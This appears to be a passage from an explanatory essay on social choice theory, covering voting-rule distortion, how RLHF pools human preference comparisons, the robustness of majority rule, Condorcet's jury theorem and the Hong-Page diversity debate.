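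With more than two options, the size of the loss depends heavily on what one assumes about people's values. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) summarises the classic results for the case where each voter's values add up to 1. Other research places voters and options in a space and treats a voter's distance from an option as the voter's loss. Distortion is then the total distance to the chosen option divided by the total distance to the best one. The table gives bounds for *m* options.

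| Assumption | Rules | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Each voter's values add up to 1 | Any rule without chance | Grows at least as fast as *m*² |
| Each voter's values add up to 1 | Borda count | Unlimited |
| Each voter's values add up to 1 | Any rule, including those that use chance | Grows at least as fast as √*m* |
| Losses are distances | Best rule without chance | 3 |
| Losses are distances | Best known rule with chance | About 2.75 |

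The distance assumption helps because it rules out many extreme patterns in how much people value the options. Suppose two possible sites for a clinic, A and B, are 2 km apart. Fifty-one residents live halfway between them, very slightly nearer to A, and 49 live next to B. The majority chooses A, and the residents' journeys total about 149 km, compared with about 51 km if the clinic were at B. This is nearly the worst that can happen with two sites. The distance assumption is reasonable for clinics and perhaps for parties on a left-right scale, but a person's views on abortion, parking and war may not fit any model based on distance.

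The Borda count has unlimited distortion because it can choose an option that nobody values. For example, three voters might rank four options A-X-B-C, B-X-C-A and C-X-A-B. A first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one, so X wins with six points to four for each of the others. If each voter values only their first choice, X is worthless to everyone. The ballots would look the same if each voter valued X almost as much as their first choice, which would make X by far the best option. Because distortion measures the worst case, it penalises choosing a compromise like X. The best rule without chance, by this measure, is plurality voting, which counts only first choices, so X always loses. Gölz and colleagues regard this as an unnatural recommendation, since most specialists think poorly of plurality.

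Distortion also assumes that one person's welfare can offset another's. Many economists, including Arrow, have denied that comparing welfare between people means anything. Even people who accept such comparisons may care about more than the total. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but someone worried about very bad results has a reason to prefer the first. A rule with low distortion is efficient on average but may still protect the worst-off poorly.

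### Training AI models on pooled comparisons

Developers of AI models face the same problem when users disagree about what makes a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

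Developers originally treated disagreement in the comparisons as noise around a single correct judgment. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with enough data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, the scores rank the answers exactly as a voting rule called the Borda count would, by how often each answer beats a randomly chosen alternative. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and may deprive poorer students of their chance to afford college.

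Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that the people making the comparisons can have a reason to misreport their preferences, much as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem would suggest. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses ways of combining preferences that remove this incentive, with random dictatorship as its main example.

Real reward models can do worse than the Borda count. They must score answers that nobody has compared, so they rely on features that many answers share. Improving the fit for one pair may therefore worsen it for another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, in a simplified model of this process, an answer that everyone prefers to another can still receive the lower score. All standard voting rules avoid that failure. Near-copies of an answer can also change the scores, so the outcome may depend on how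 many paraphrases the developers happened to collect.

The later stage of training can enlarge the majority's advantage. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) calculates that, with typical penalties, training in effect raises the shares of support for two conflicting answers to the 10th or 100th power. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one answer, 40 per cent prefer the other, and the model originally gave both equally often. Raising 60/40 to the 10th power gives odds of about 58 to 1, so the model gives the majority's answer about 98 per cent of the time.

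Gölz and colleagues measured the possible loss of welfare. They assume that a person who values two answers at *u* and *v*, each between 0 and 1, chooses the first with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(*u* − *v*))).

β measures how reliably people's choices follow their values. When β is small, people often pick the option they like less, especially when they hardly care which they get. How often they make this mistake therefore gives some evidence of how strongly they feel, which would be missing if they always picked the option they preferred.

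But they don't reveal enough. Suppose β is 5. One fifth of users gain 1 from answer A and nothing from any other, while everyone else gains 0.1 from every answer except A. The first group chooses A over a rival 99.3 per cent of the time. The rest prefer the rival, but so weakly that they still choose A 38 per cent of the time. Overall, A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and so does every other answer (a tiny change in the size of the groups makes the tie exact). But A is worth 0.2 to the average user and the other answers only 0.08. Someone who sees one comparison from each user has to guess which answer is best on average, and if there are many answers the guess will nearly always be wrong.

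Using cases of this kind, Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + *e*^(−β)) / (1 − *e*^(−β))

if each person makes only one comparison. This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when it is 5 and 5 when it is 10. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It trains a model to win at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other model that stays equally close to the original. Faced with Condorcet's three voters, it would give A, B and C a third of the time each.

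They found that RLHF could do far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially with β. In their example, nearly all comparisons involve an answer C, which the model rarely gives and the penalty keeps rare. The scores of answers A and B therefore depend mostly on how often each beats C. A is worth far more to the average user, but a small minority loves B, so B beats C slightly more often than A does. Training then moves the model from A to B.

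This example depends on a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model normally gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) showed that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. When there is no mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. According to the paper's summary, a mismatch causes only moderate loss unless it is extreme. The earlier result is therefore more a reason to be careful about which answers people compare than a reason to abandon RLHF, although part of the loss is unavoidable either way.

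Language models can also give different people different answers, which legislatures usually cannot do. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, designed a method that does this for overlapping groups of users. They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison per person. For each group, they divided the welfare from its best single policy by the welfare it got, so a higher ratio is worse. In the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.08 under their method and 1.28 under Nash learning, which learned what the whole population liked. Serving the coffees at random scored 1.12, so the worst-served group did worse under Nash learning than under random choice. The experiment was exploratory, and Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the data. Separate answers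 also don't help when everyone must live with the same decision, such as whether a model should assist with dangerous research.

Conitzer and colleagues proposed a broader remedy in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). They argued that developers already make collective choices when they train a model and should make them deliberately, using findings about voting rules from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. Developers would have to decide whose feedback to collect, what to ask and how to combine the answers. For example, they could have several people rank the same model outputs, combine the rankings with a voting rule and train the reward model on the result. The proposal also covers written principles for a model's behaviour, on which some developers have consulted the public. By Arrow's theorem,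 no voting rule has every attractive property, but a developer who picks one openly can at least defend the choice.

### Which losses are peculiar to voting

A single ruler would not avoid all these losses. In the earlier example, 51 people slightly prefer A and 49 badly want B. Their ballots would look the same if the 51 valued A at 1 and B at 0, while the 49 valued B at 0.51 and A at 0.49. A would then have three times B's total welfare. A ruler who knew only how many people prefer each option could not distinguish the two cases, and A would be the safer guess. Similarly, no way of combining the coin-flip comparisons of AI answers would recover the information they lack.

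Asking people how strongly they feel helps only if they answer honestly. Suppose each of the 100 people voted for an option with a probability equal to its value to them. On average, A would get 26 votes and B 74, which matches the total welfare each option provides. But someone who slightly prefers A does better by always voting for A. A ruler who consults the public has the same problem, because people who know that strong feelings count will exaggerate theirs.

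More detailed questions can recover some of the lost information. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one reveals how many people hold each type of preference. The time people take to choose also gives some indication of how much they care. Elected governments and dictators can both learn about preferences from surveys, petitions and prices, although people who fear a dictator have less reason to be frank.

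Other losses do come from voting itself. A ballot that records only first choices leaves out voters' views of the other options, which they could easily have given. When majority preferences form a cycle, a chair can influence the result by choosing the order of votes, whereas a single decision-maker has no such order to manipulate. A majority can also win when everybody knows that the minority cares far more. A ruler who knew this and wanted the greatest total benefit could choose the minority's option.

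Voters can recover part of that last loss by trading votes, which Buchanan and Tullock thought could make strength of feeling count. Suppose the group faces a hundred such decisions, and chance determines who is in the lukewarm majority each time. If everyone votes on their own preference, each person can expect a total of about 26. If the lukewarm majority always gives way in return for the same treatment later, each person can expect about 74. Everyone then has a reason to accept the bargain, provided they trust one another to keep it. But if the same 51 people are in the majority every time, they would lose 0.02 per decision by giving way and get nothing in return, so the other 49 would go on getting zero.

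## In what sense majority rule is robust

Majority rule can produce contradictory results, and it can override a minority that cares far more than the majority does. Economists have nevertheless proved that, by certain standards, it is the best rule or even the only acceptable one, and they have described it as robust. The proofs are sound, but each depends on a particular idea of what a good rule does. The cautious argument depends on a different idea, that a good rule prevents very bad results.

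### The chance of getting one's way

In 1969 Douglas Rae and the political theorist Michael Taylor considered a group that must choose a voting rule before knowing which yes-or-no questions it will face. They judged rules by their responsiveness, the probability that the group's decision agrees with a given member's preference. Even without knowing the questions, members can prefer a rule that makes them more likely to get their way.

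Suppose that three people are each equally likely to want yes or no, independently of one another. They all agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise they split two to one. Under majority rule, the average chance of getting one's way is therefore

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 75 per cent.

If one of the three decides everything, that person always wins and the others win half the time, for an average of 67 per cent. If a proposal passes only when all three vote yes, the average is 62.5 per cent.

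According to the Rae-Taylor theorem, no rule lets more people get their way on average than majority rule. Under majority rule the larger group wins, so at least as many people get their way as under any other rule on each question, and therefore on average. Rae and Taylor assumed that people's preferences were independent and that everyone had the same probability of supporting a proposal, but the argument works without these assumptions.

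The advantage can be very small. If voters' preferences are independent and evenly divided, the average voter gets their way about 54 per cent of the time in a group of 101 and 50.04 per cent of the time in a group of a million. The figure is usually higher in real electorates because many people want the same thing for the same reasons. If the winning side typically has 60 per cent of the votes, the average voter gets their way 60 per cent of the time.

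### When nobody knows the odds

A group may have no idea how its members' preferences will be distributed. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2017) looked for voting rules that meet a minimum standard however those preferences turn out to be distributed. A rule is a poor choice if every member gets their way less than half the time, because every member would do better under the opposite rule, which always gives the other answer.

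Nakada and colleagues use "robust" in a narrow sense. A rule is robust if at least one voter gets their way more than half the time, whatever the distribution of preferences. It is strongly robust if the average voter does.

Their example of a failure is a two-thirds rule in a very large electorate. Suppose each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of favouring any proposal. About 60 per cent then vote yes, which is less than two thirds, so the proposal almost surely fails. Each voter therefore gets their way only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent under majority rule.

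Nine voters with the same odds would fare better under the two-thirds rule, because at least six would often happen to vote yes. Each would get their way about 63 per cent of the time. But if each proposal has exactly five supporters, picked at random, every proposal fails and each voter gets their way only four times in nine.

A dictatorship is robust in this narrow sense, since the dictator always gets their way, but it is not strongly robust. If the other two members of a group of three always disagree with the dictator, members get their way one third of the time on average. The table compares four rules for a group of nine.

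| Rule | Average when yes and no are equally likely | Lowest possible average | Robust? | Strongly robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 63.7% | 55.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Two thirds needed for yes | 60.9% | 44.4% | No | No |
| All nine needed for yes | 50.2% | 11.1% | No | No |
| One member decides | 55.6% | 11.1% | Yes | No |

By this measure, the worst case is the same under unanimity as under dictatorship. One person's wish prevails over the other eight in both.

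When the number of voters is odd, simple majority is the only strongly robust rule. Any other rule must side with the smaller group for at least one combination of votes. If that combination occurs every time, voters on average get their way less than half the time. The proof is this short because strong robustness is close to a restatement of majority rule, since it requires that more people get their way than not on every question. The theorem therefore gives little reason for someone who doubts that this is what matters to change their mind.

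With an even number of voters, no rule is strongly robust, because in a tie exactly half get their way whichever option wins. A casting vote makes majority rule robust, but votes then no longer count exactly equally. A chair who belongs to the group has slightly more weight than the other members. An outsider who votes only to break ties, like the Vice President in the United States Senate, is equivalent to an extra voter with a weight close to zero.

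The theory assumes equality. A rule that treats all voters alike is robust if and only if it is strongly robust. Other rules can be robust while giving some voters many more votes than others or, in the extreme case, making one voter a dictator. The theorem therefore gives someone who doubts that votes should be equal no reason to accept equality, unless they already care about the average voter.

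Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) revised the paper, under the same title, for the journal Social Choice and Welfare. The new version lets a group consider only the distributions it thinks possible, so a two-thirds rule can meet the standard if the group knows that narrow majorities are unusual. In a group of nine, for example, the rule gives the average voter more than an even chance as long as exactly five yes votes occur less than half the time.

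A worst case in these papers is a distribution of preferences under which few people get their way. If five of nine members want to put the group's savings into a fraud, majority rule still counts as a success, because those five get what they want. The results apply to the part of the cautious argument's first premise about what people will want, but they do not show who would rule well.

### More than two options

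The results so far cover only questions with two answers, and somebody has to reduce a problem to two answers first. In the 2016 referendum, a majority of British voters chose to leave the European Union. "Leave" covered many possible arrangements, and in March 2019 the House of Commons voted on eight ways to proceed and rejected all of them.

Two options are the easy case for majority rule. The American mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must always give a result, even if that is a tie, count every vote equally, and treat both options alike. An extra vote for an option that is tied or ahead must also make that option the outright winner. Since votes count equally, only the totals matter, and equal totals must produce a tie because the rule treats the options alike. One more vote then breaks the tie, so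 the option with more votes wins.

In *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2008) extended this kind of reasoning to three or more options. They define majority rule as choosing the option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. They considered five conditions and noted which other rules would do at least as well as majority rule if one condition were missing.

| Condition | Meaning | Rules that do at least as well without it |
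|---|---|---|
| Pareto | An option does not win if everyone prefers another available one | Minority rule, which picks the option that loses every head-to-head vote |
| Anonymity | All votes count equally | Dictatorship |
| Neutrality | All options get the same treatment | Unanimity, with a fixed order of options as the default |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The winner still wins if a losing option drops out | Borda count, plurality voting |
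| Decisiveness | There is one winner, except in rare ties | Supermajority rules |

No rule meets all five conditions for every possible set of preferences, a result closely related to Arrow's theorem. Dasgupta and Maskin therefore asked which rule meets them across the widest range of preferences. They considered restrictions on how voters might rank candidates. One is that voters rank candidates by closeness on a left-right scale. In the American presidential election of 2000, a Gore supporter was unlikely to prefer Buchanan to Bush, who was closer to Gore. Another restriction appeared in the French election of 2002, when polls suggested that nearly everyone ranked Le Pen either first or last among the three main candidates.

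Majority rule meets all five conditions in both situations, because the rankings that remain cannot form a cycle. The Borda count requires a much stricter limit on the rankings voters use. Three options can be ranked in six ways, and the Borda count is sure to meet the conditions only if voters use at most two of them, whereas majority rule can meet them with four.

The main theorem shows that majority rule meets the five conditions wherever any other rule does. It also shows that if another rule ever disagrees with majority rule where majority rule meets the conditions, there is some other set of rankings for which majority rule meets them and the other rule does not. This is a strong form of robustness because the comparison does not depend on how likely each set of rankings is.

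But a rule can meet all five conditions and still choose badly, because they concern the procedure rather than the outcome. In the earlier example of 51 lukewarm voters and 49 keen ones, majority rule meets every condition yet loses most of the available benefit.

### Strategic voting

In *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) added a sixth condition, that no group of voters should gain by misreporting its preferences. They illustrated such misreporting with invented figures for the 2016 Republican primaries.

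| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 35% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 25% | Kasich | Rubio | Trump |

Under plurality voting, Trump wins with 40 per cent, although 60 per cent prefer both of his rivals to him. Kasich's supporters could stop Trump by voting for Rubio, but only if they knew how others would vote and acted together. Under majority rule they can vote honestly, and Kasich wins by beating Trump 60 to 40 and Rubio 65 to 35.

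Letting voters grade the candidates does not remove the problem, because voters can gain by exaggerating. Dasgupta and Maskin proved that, apart from rare exceptions such as ties, any decisive rule that gives voters no reason to lie must ignore strength of feeling and use only rankings. Such a rule therefore cannot use the information that would protect a minority with strong preferences.

They also proved that wherever any rule meets all six conditions, that rule is majority rule. The reason is easiest to see with two options, where if a rule let the smaller side win, some voters could gain by lying about their preferences. Suppose B won when 60 per cent preferred A. Since the rule treats the options alike, A would win when 60 per cent preferred B. But then a third of B's supporters could pretend to prefer A, which would make the reported split 60 to 40 for A, and B would win.

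The proof first assumes that people lie only by reporting rankings that someone might really hold. If they can report any ranking, they may create a cycle. Rubio's supporters, for example, could falsely rank Kasich last. Trump would then beat Kasich, Kasich would still beat Rubio, and Rubio would still beat Trump. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest then drawing the winner at random. They treat the risk of getting Trump as enough to deter Rubio's supporters from lying, but a supporter who saw little difference between Trump and Kasich might take the gamble.

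### Unequal stakes

Responsiveness counts every win equally, whether it concerns a bench or a house. If some members always have more at stake, one remedy is to give them more votes. The economist Marc Fleurbaey extended the Rae-Taylor theorem to show that weighted majority rule produces the greatest total benefit if votes are proportional to stakes. But somebody must measure the stakes, and members may again exaggerate theirs.

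Majority rule has a different problem when the stakes change from one question to the next. Suppose three flat owners vote on three questions, and on each question a different owner loses to the other two. Each owner wins twice and loses once. But if each owner's one loss hurts them more than their two wins help them, all three would have been better off with the opposite of every decision, so majority rule fails the minimum standard.

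In an appendix to the 2025 paper, Nakada and colleagues found that small variations in stakes do not change which rules are robust. But if stakes can vary widely enough, only a dictatorship is robust. For three people, a sevenfold variation is enough. A dictator never loses a vote, including the votes that matter most to them. This result shows that the case for majority rule depends heavily on stakes being fairly even. It is hardly an argument for dictatorship, because a rule can be robust while satisfying only one person.

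### Groups that always lose

Strong robustness is a claim about averages, so it does not protect a permanent minority. Suppose that 60 per cent of a population always vote one way and 40 per cent the other. The majority always gets its way and the minority never does, so people get their way 60 per cent of the time on average. The average would be the same if chance decided who was in the majority on each question, but then each person would get their way 60 per cent of the time.

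People choosing a rule without knowing which group they will belong to would expect the same average in both societies, but in the divided one they would face a 40 per cent chance of losing every vote for life. Anyone who accepts the cautious argument's second premise, that very bad results deserve heavy weight, should care about that risk. Popper's safeguard also fails for the minority, because they can never outvote the government they want to remove.

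Drawing one ballot at random would serve the minority better. The minority would win 40 per cent of the time and the majority 60 per cent, so the average voter would get their way 52 per cent of the time. With an odd number of voters, a random ballot always gives the average voter more than an even chance, because the larger side is more likely to win. This makes it strongly robust too, but the theorem that singles out majority rule covers only rules that do not use chance. A random ballot has a lower average than majority rule, but nobody loses every time.

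Northern Ireland had this problem and adopted another remedy, which has a drawback. The Ulster Unionist Party governed without interruption from 1921 to 1972, while the parties of the mainly Catholic nationalist minority never held office. Since the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, important decisions in the Northern Ireland Assembly have needed substantial support from both unionists and nationalists. Neither side can outvote the other on these matters, but each can bring government to a halt. The region had no functioning executive from 2017 to 2020 and again from 2022 to 2024.

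### Supermajorities and high stakes

In Buchanan and Tullock's model, decisions that could do great harm should require wider agreement, but the two-thirds rule is not robust in Nakada and colleagues' sense. The conflict arises because, in the robustness results, blocking a change that someone wants is exactly as bad as imposing a change that someone opposes.

Suppose instead that a proposal would bring each supporter a gain of 1 and each opponent a loss of *L*. If a share *s* of the group supports it, the gains exceed the losses when

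*s* > *L*(1 − *s*), which means *s* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

If *L* is 1, the group should require a simple majority. If *L* is 2, it should require two thirds, and if *L* is 9, 90 per cent. But if opponents lose only half as much as supporters gain, one third should be enough. A supermajority is therefore justified only when opponents of a change typically have more to lose than its supporters have to gain, and high stakes alone are not enough. This condition is plausible for a law that would take away people's property or liberty, but much less so for a decision about whether to build a flood barrier.

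Dasgupta and Maskin face the same issue in their neutrality condition, which requires a voting rule to treat all options alike. They think this is natural for candidates for office, but they accept that a constitution may deserve special protection from change, as in the United States. When they dropped neutrality in a follow-up paper, a form of unanimity rule became the most robust. Under this rule the options have a fixed order, and an earlier option beats a later one unless everyone prefers the later one. Whether majority rule or unanimity rule is the most robust thus depends on whether the existing arrangement should have an advantage.

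In these models, the group votes on every question under the same rule, whatever the result of the last vote. Real majorities can use one victory to prevent later defeats, by redrawing electoral districts, packing courts or jailing their opponents. *L* may be very large for such measures, because the losers may also lose their chance of winning later votes. That is a reason to require more than a simple majority for changes to elections and courts, even in a group that decides everything else by simple majority.

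## Whether many people judge better than a few

A responsive voting rule will still let a majority put the group's savings into a fraud. Someone who fears very bad results will care more about whether voters can recognise a fraud, and whether many people do so more reliably than a single treasurer. Philosophers use the word "epistemic", meaning concerned with knowledge, for arguments that many people judge better than a few. These arguments assume that a decision can be right or wrong by some standard other than the vote itself. That assumption is easier to accept about a fraud than about the proper level of taxation, where people also disagree about what to aim for.

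### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet published the best-known epistemic argument in 1785, in the same work as his voting cycle. A group decides a yes-or-no question by majority, and one answer is correct. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Competence: each voter is more likely than not to be right. In the simplest version, everyone has the same probability *p* of being right.
- Independence: one voter's being right makes no difference to the probability that another is.
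- Sincerity: people vote for the answer they believe is correct.

For an odd number of voters *n*, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick the *k* voters who are right. With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right 21.6 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent of the time. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. The theorem says that when *p* is above one half, this figure rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

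| Each voter is right | 3 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 48.5% | 42% | 26% | 2.3% |
| 51% | 51.5% | 58% | 74% | 97.7% |
| 55% | 57.5% | 84% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

(The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on democracy gives 99.97 per cent for 10,000 voters at 51 per cent, but the formula gives about 97.7. Reaching 99.97 would take about 29,000 voters.)

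A large number of voters can thus make up for a lack of individual skill. About 160 voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time do as well as one expert who is right 90 per cent of the time. But the theorem also implies, as the top row of the table shows, that if each voter is right slightly less than half the time, a large electorate is almost always wrong, and a small committee would be wrong less often.

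### Shared errors

Ignorance alone does not push voters' average chance of being right below one half, but a small shared bias can. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 voters know the answer and the other 9,000 guess at random. The guesses nearly cancel out, so the informed voters decide the result almost every time. But if the guessers lean 57 to 43 towards the wrong answer, perhaps because it sounds more patriotic, they outvote the informed voters almost every time.

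Independence is also hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another's votes, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, votes can still depend on common causes. Voters hear the same witnesses, read the same reports and use the same concepts, so when one voter is wrong, others are more likely to be wrong too. Suppose 11,000 voters are split evenly among eleven newspapers and vote as their paper recommends, and each paper is independently right 55 per cent of the time. The majority is then right 63 per cent of the time, because the electorate has only eleven independent opinions.

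Members of a legislature can also share an error. In August 1964 the United States Congress authorised the use of force in Vietnam after reports of two attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. The House voted for it by 416 to 0 and the Senate by 88 to 2. Historians now think that the second attack almost certainly never happened. Having more than five hundred legislators vote gave little protection against the error, because they all relied on the same reports.

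### Insincere votes

People who all want a correct verdict may still vote against their own opinions. The encyclopedia gives the example of a nine-member jury deciding by majority. A juror who believes the defendant is guilty notices that her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case, four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent, which may give her enough doubt to vote for acquittal. If every juror reasons this way, they unanimously acquit someone whom all nine think guilty. This outcome is not stable, however, because each juror's reasoning assumes that the others vote honestly.

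In a large electorate, a voter has only a tiny chance of casting the deciding vote, so even a slight wish to vote honestly outweighs any strategic reason not to. That tiny chance also gives people little reason to study the question, and critics of equal voting treat this as grounds for restricting the vote.

More commonly, people depart from sincerity by voting for their own interest. The theorem can still partly apply. Suppose that option A would benefit 60 per cent of 10,000 voters and harm the rest, and that each voter has a 55 per cent chance of recognising which option is better for them. A then receives 51 per cent of the votes on average and wins about 98 per cent of the time. The vote reliably selects the option that benefits most people, but that option may be the wrong one if the other 40 per cent have far more at stake. In elections, some people often vote for whoever they think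 would be best for the country, while others vote for whoever they think would be best for themselves.

### Repaired versions of the theorem

One way to repair the jury theorem is to apply it separately to each set of circumstances that voters share, such as the evidence they have all seen. Once that evidence is fixed, one voter's mistake gives no further reason to expect another's, so it becomes plausible that voters err independently. But this version requires voters to be right more often than not whatever the evidence is, even when witnesses lie convincingly. Holding more shared influences fixed makes independence more plausible, but it also makes it less plausible that voters are this competent.

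The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann avoided this dilemma in 2013 by weakening the competence assumption. Voters can sometimes be worse than chance, provided that their competence is 55 per cent at least as often as it is 45 per cent, and likewise for any other two levels equally far above and below 50 per cent. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability no longer approaches certainty. It approaches the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way.

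Suppose, for example, that the evidence is sound in nine cases out of ten and misleading in the other. Each voter is right 60 per cent of the time when the evidence is sound, but only 40 per cent when it is misleading. Overall, a single voter is then right 58 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 voters about 88 per cent, and a majority of a million 90 per cent. If better journalism halved the number of misleading cases, the majority of a million would be right 95 per cent of the time. Doubling the electorate instead would leave the figure at 90 per cent.

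In this example, a majority vote is also less robust to misleading evidence than a single voter's judgment. When the evidence is misleading, a single voter still has a 40 per cent chance of being right, but a majority vote of 101 people has only a 2 per cent chance. A large group is right more often than one person overall, but it is almost sure to fail when everyone has the same false information. If those cases include the decisions that could do the most harm, such as going to war, the group's higher average accuracy may not make up for its failures.

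Discussion before a vote makes people's opinions less independent, because it gives them more sources in common, but it also gives each person more information. According to the encyclopedia, discussion usually improves judgment, although groups sometimes spread misleading evidence or follow a bad leader.

The repaired versions also assume that all voters are equally competent. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time is joined by two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79 per cent of the time. If the two were each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority would be right 93 per cent of the time. A group that knows who its expert is may therefore do better to let that person decide, but a group that doesn't know and has to draw its decision-makers at random should still draw many. The jury theorem supports wide participation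 mainly when nobody can reliably tell who would judge well, which is the first premise of the cautious argument.

### Diversity and ability

Governing involves more than voting on answers, because somebody has to think of them first. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a diverse group can be better at thinking of answers than a group of the most able individuals.

Hong and Page began with a computer simulation in which programs searched for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a ring. Each searcher had three different step lengths between 1 and 20, tried in a fixed order, which allows 6,840 different searchers. It moved whenever a step led to a higher value and stopped when none did. They compared a team of the ten best searchers with a team of ten chosen at random. The members of each team took turns, each starting where the last had stopped. The random team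 did better, because the best searchers resembled one another and tended to get stuck in the same places.

The Hong-Page theorem makes a similar claim about problem-solvers in general. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four possible solutions, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each solver starts from one solution and either moves to a better one or keeps it.

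| Starting value | Solver 1 reaches | Solver 2 reaches | Solver 3 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If every starting point is equally likely, Solver 1 is the best individual, averaging 0.75, while the other two average about 0.69. A team of identical copies of Solver 1 still averages 0.75, because every copy gets stuck at 0.5. Solvers 2 and 3 together average 0.81, so two weaker solvers can beat any number of copies of the best one. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach the top, but Solvers 1 and 3 together average only 0.75, because Solver 3 can't improve on 0.5 where Solver 1 gets stuck. Differences among solvers help only when one can make progress where the others are stuck.

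The political theorist Hélène Landemore built an argument for democracy on this result in *Democratic Reason* (2013). Nobody knows in advance which problems a society will face or whose way of thinking will help with them, so including everybody is the simplest way to make sure the useful ways of thinking are present. Their presence can matter more than the ability of each participant. If she is right, we can expect democracy to make better decisions than rule by experts.

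The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that the theorem proves much less than this. It assumes that each solver sometimes fails and that every imperfect solution has some solver who can improve it. It also needs every solution to have a different value, a condition that Hong and Page left out. These assumptions almost immediately imply that all the solvers together beat copies of the best one.

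The comparison also depends on letting the same solver be picked more than once. Thompson illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws select the random team, which will almost certainly include all six solvers. The rival team is the best fifty from 10,000 throws, almost certainly fifty copies of the best solver. In practice, an employer can't choose fifty people from six applicants, and fifty people painting a house would not all paint the same wall.

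Thompson repeated the simulation and got the same result, but she denied that diversity explained it. Hong and Page measured how much two searchers differ by counting the positions in which their step lengths disagree. When she formed teams as diverse as possible by this measure, they did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that the experiment illustrated the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had known for decades.

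Romaniega also objects to applying the theorem to politics. The theorem requires all the solvers to rank the solutions identically, but citizens disagree about which results are better. It also implies that the random team always reaches the best solution unanimously, which no parliament does. Using assumptions he considers more realistic, including that there are no clones, he proves the opposite result, that ability beats diversity. He thinks this kind of reasoning, properly applied, would support a form of epistocracy.

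Philosophers including Daniel Singer have defended the diversity explanation. His *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) replies that Thompson's argument depends on how one measures diversity. The measure she tested is odd because it treats a searcher with steps 10, 6 and 17 as completely different from one with steps 17, 10 and 6, although they use the same three steps. In the sample teams that Thompson prints, the ten best searchers together use only 10 of the 20 possible step lengths, while the ten random searchers use 19. By that count the random team is much more diverse, and it has more ways of moving on when it is stuck.

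The defence does not establish the general claim. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) changed the simulation so that nearby points had similar values, and found that the advantage of random teams depended heavily on how random the values were. Where a skill that works in one place also works elsewhere, the best individuals can form the better team. Hong and Page's result therefore shows that a varied group can outperform a group of similar experts, but not that it usually will. Landemore still needs evidence that ordinary citizens can make progress where experts get stuck. Dewey's point that people know where their own troubles lie gives some reason to expect this on certain questions.

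### Errors of acceptance and errors of rejection

An organisation can approve a bad project or reject a good one, and guarding against one mistake usually makes the other more common. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) examined how an organisation's structure affects this trade-off. In a hierarchy, as they define it, a junior manager passes approved projects to a senior manager, and a project goes ahead only if both approve. In a polyarchy, either manager can launch a project alone, so a project that one rejects may still go ahead if the other approves it.

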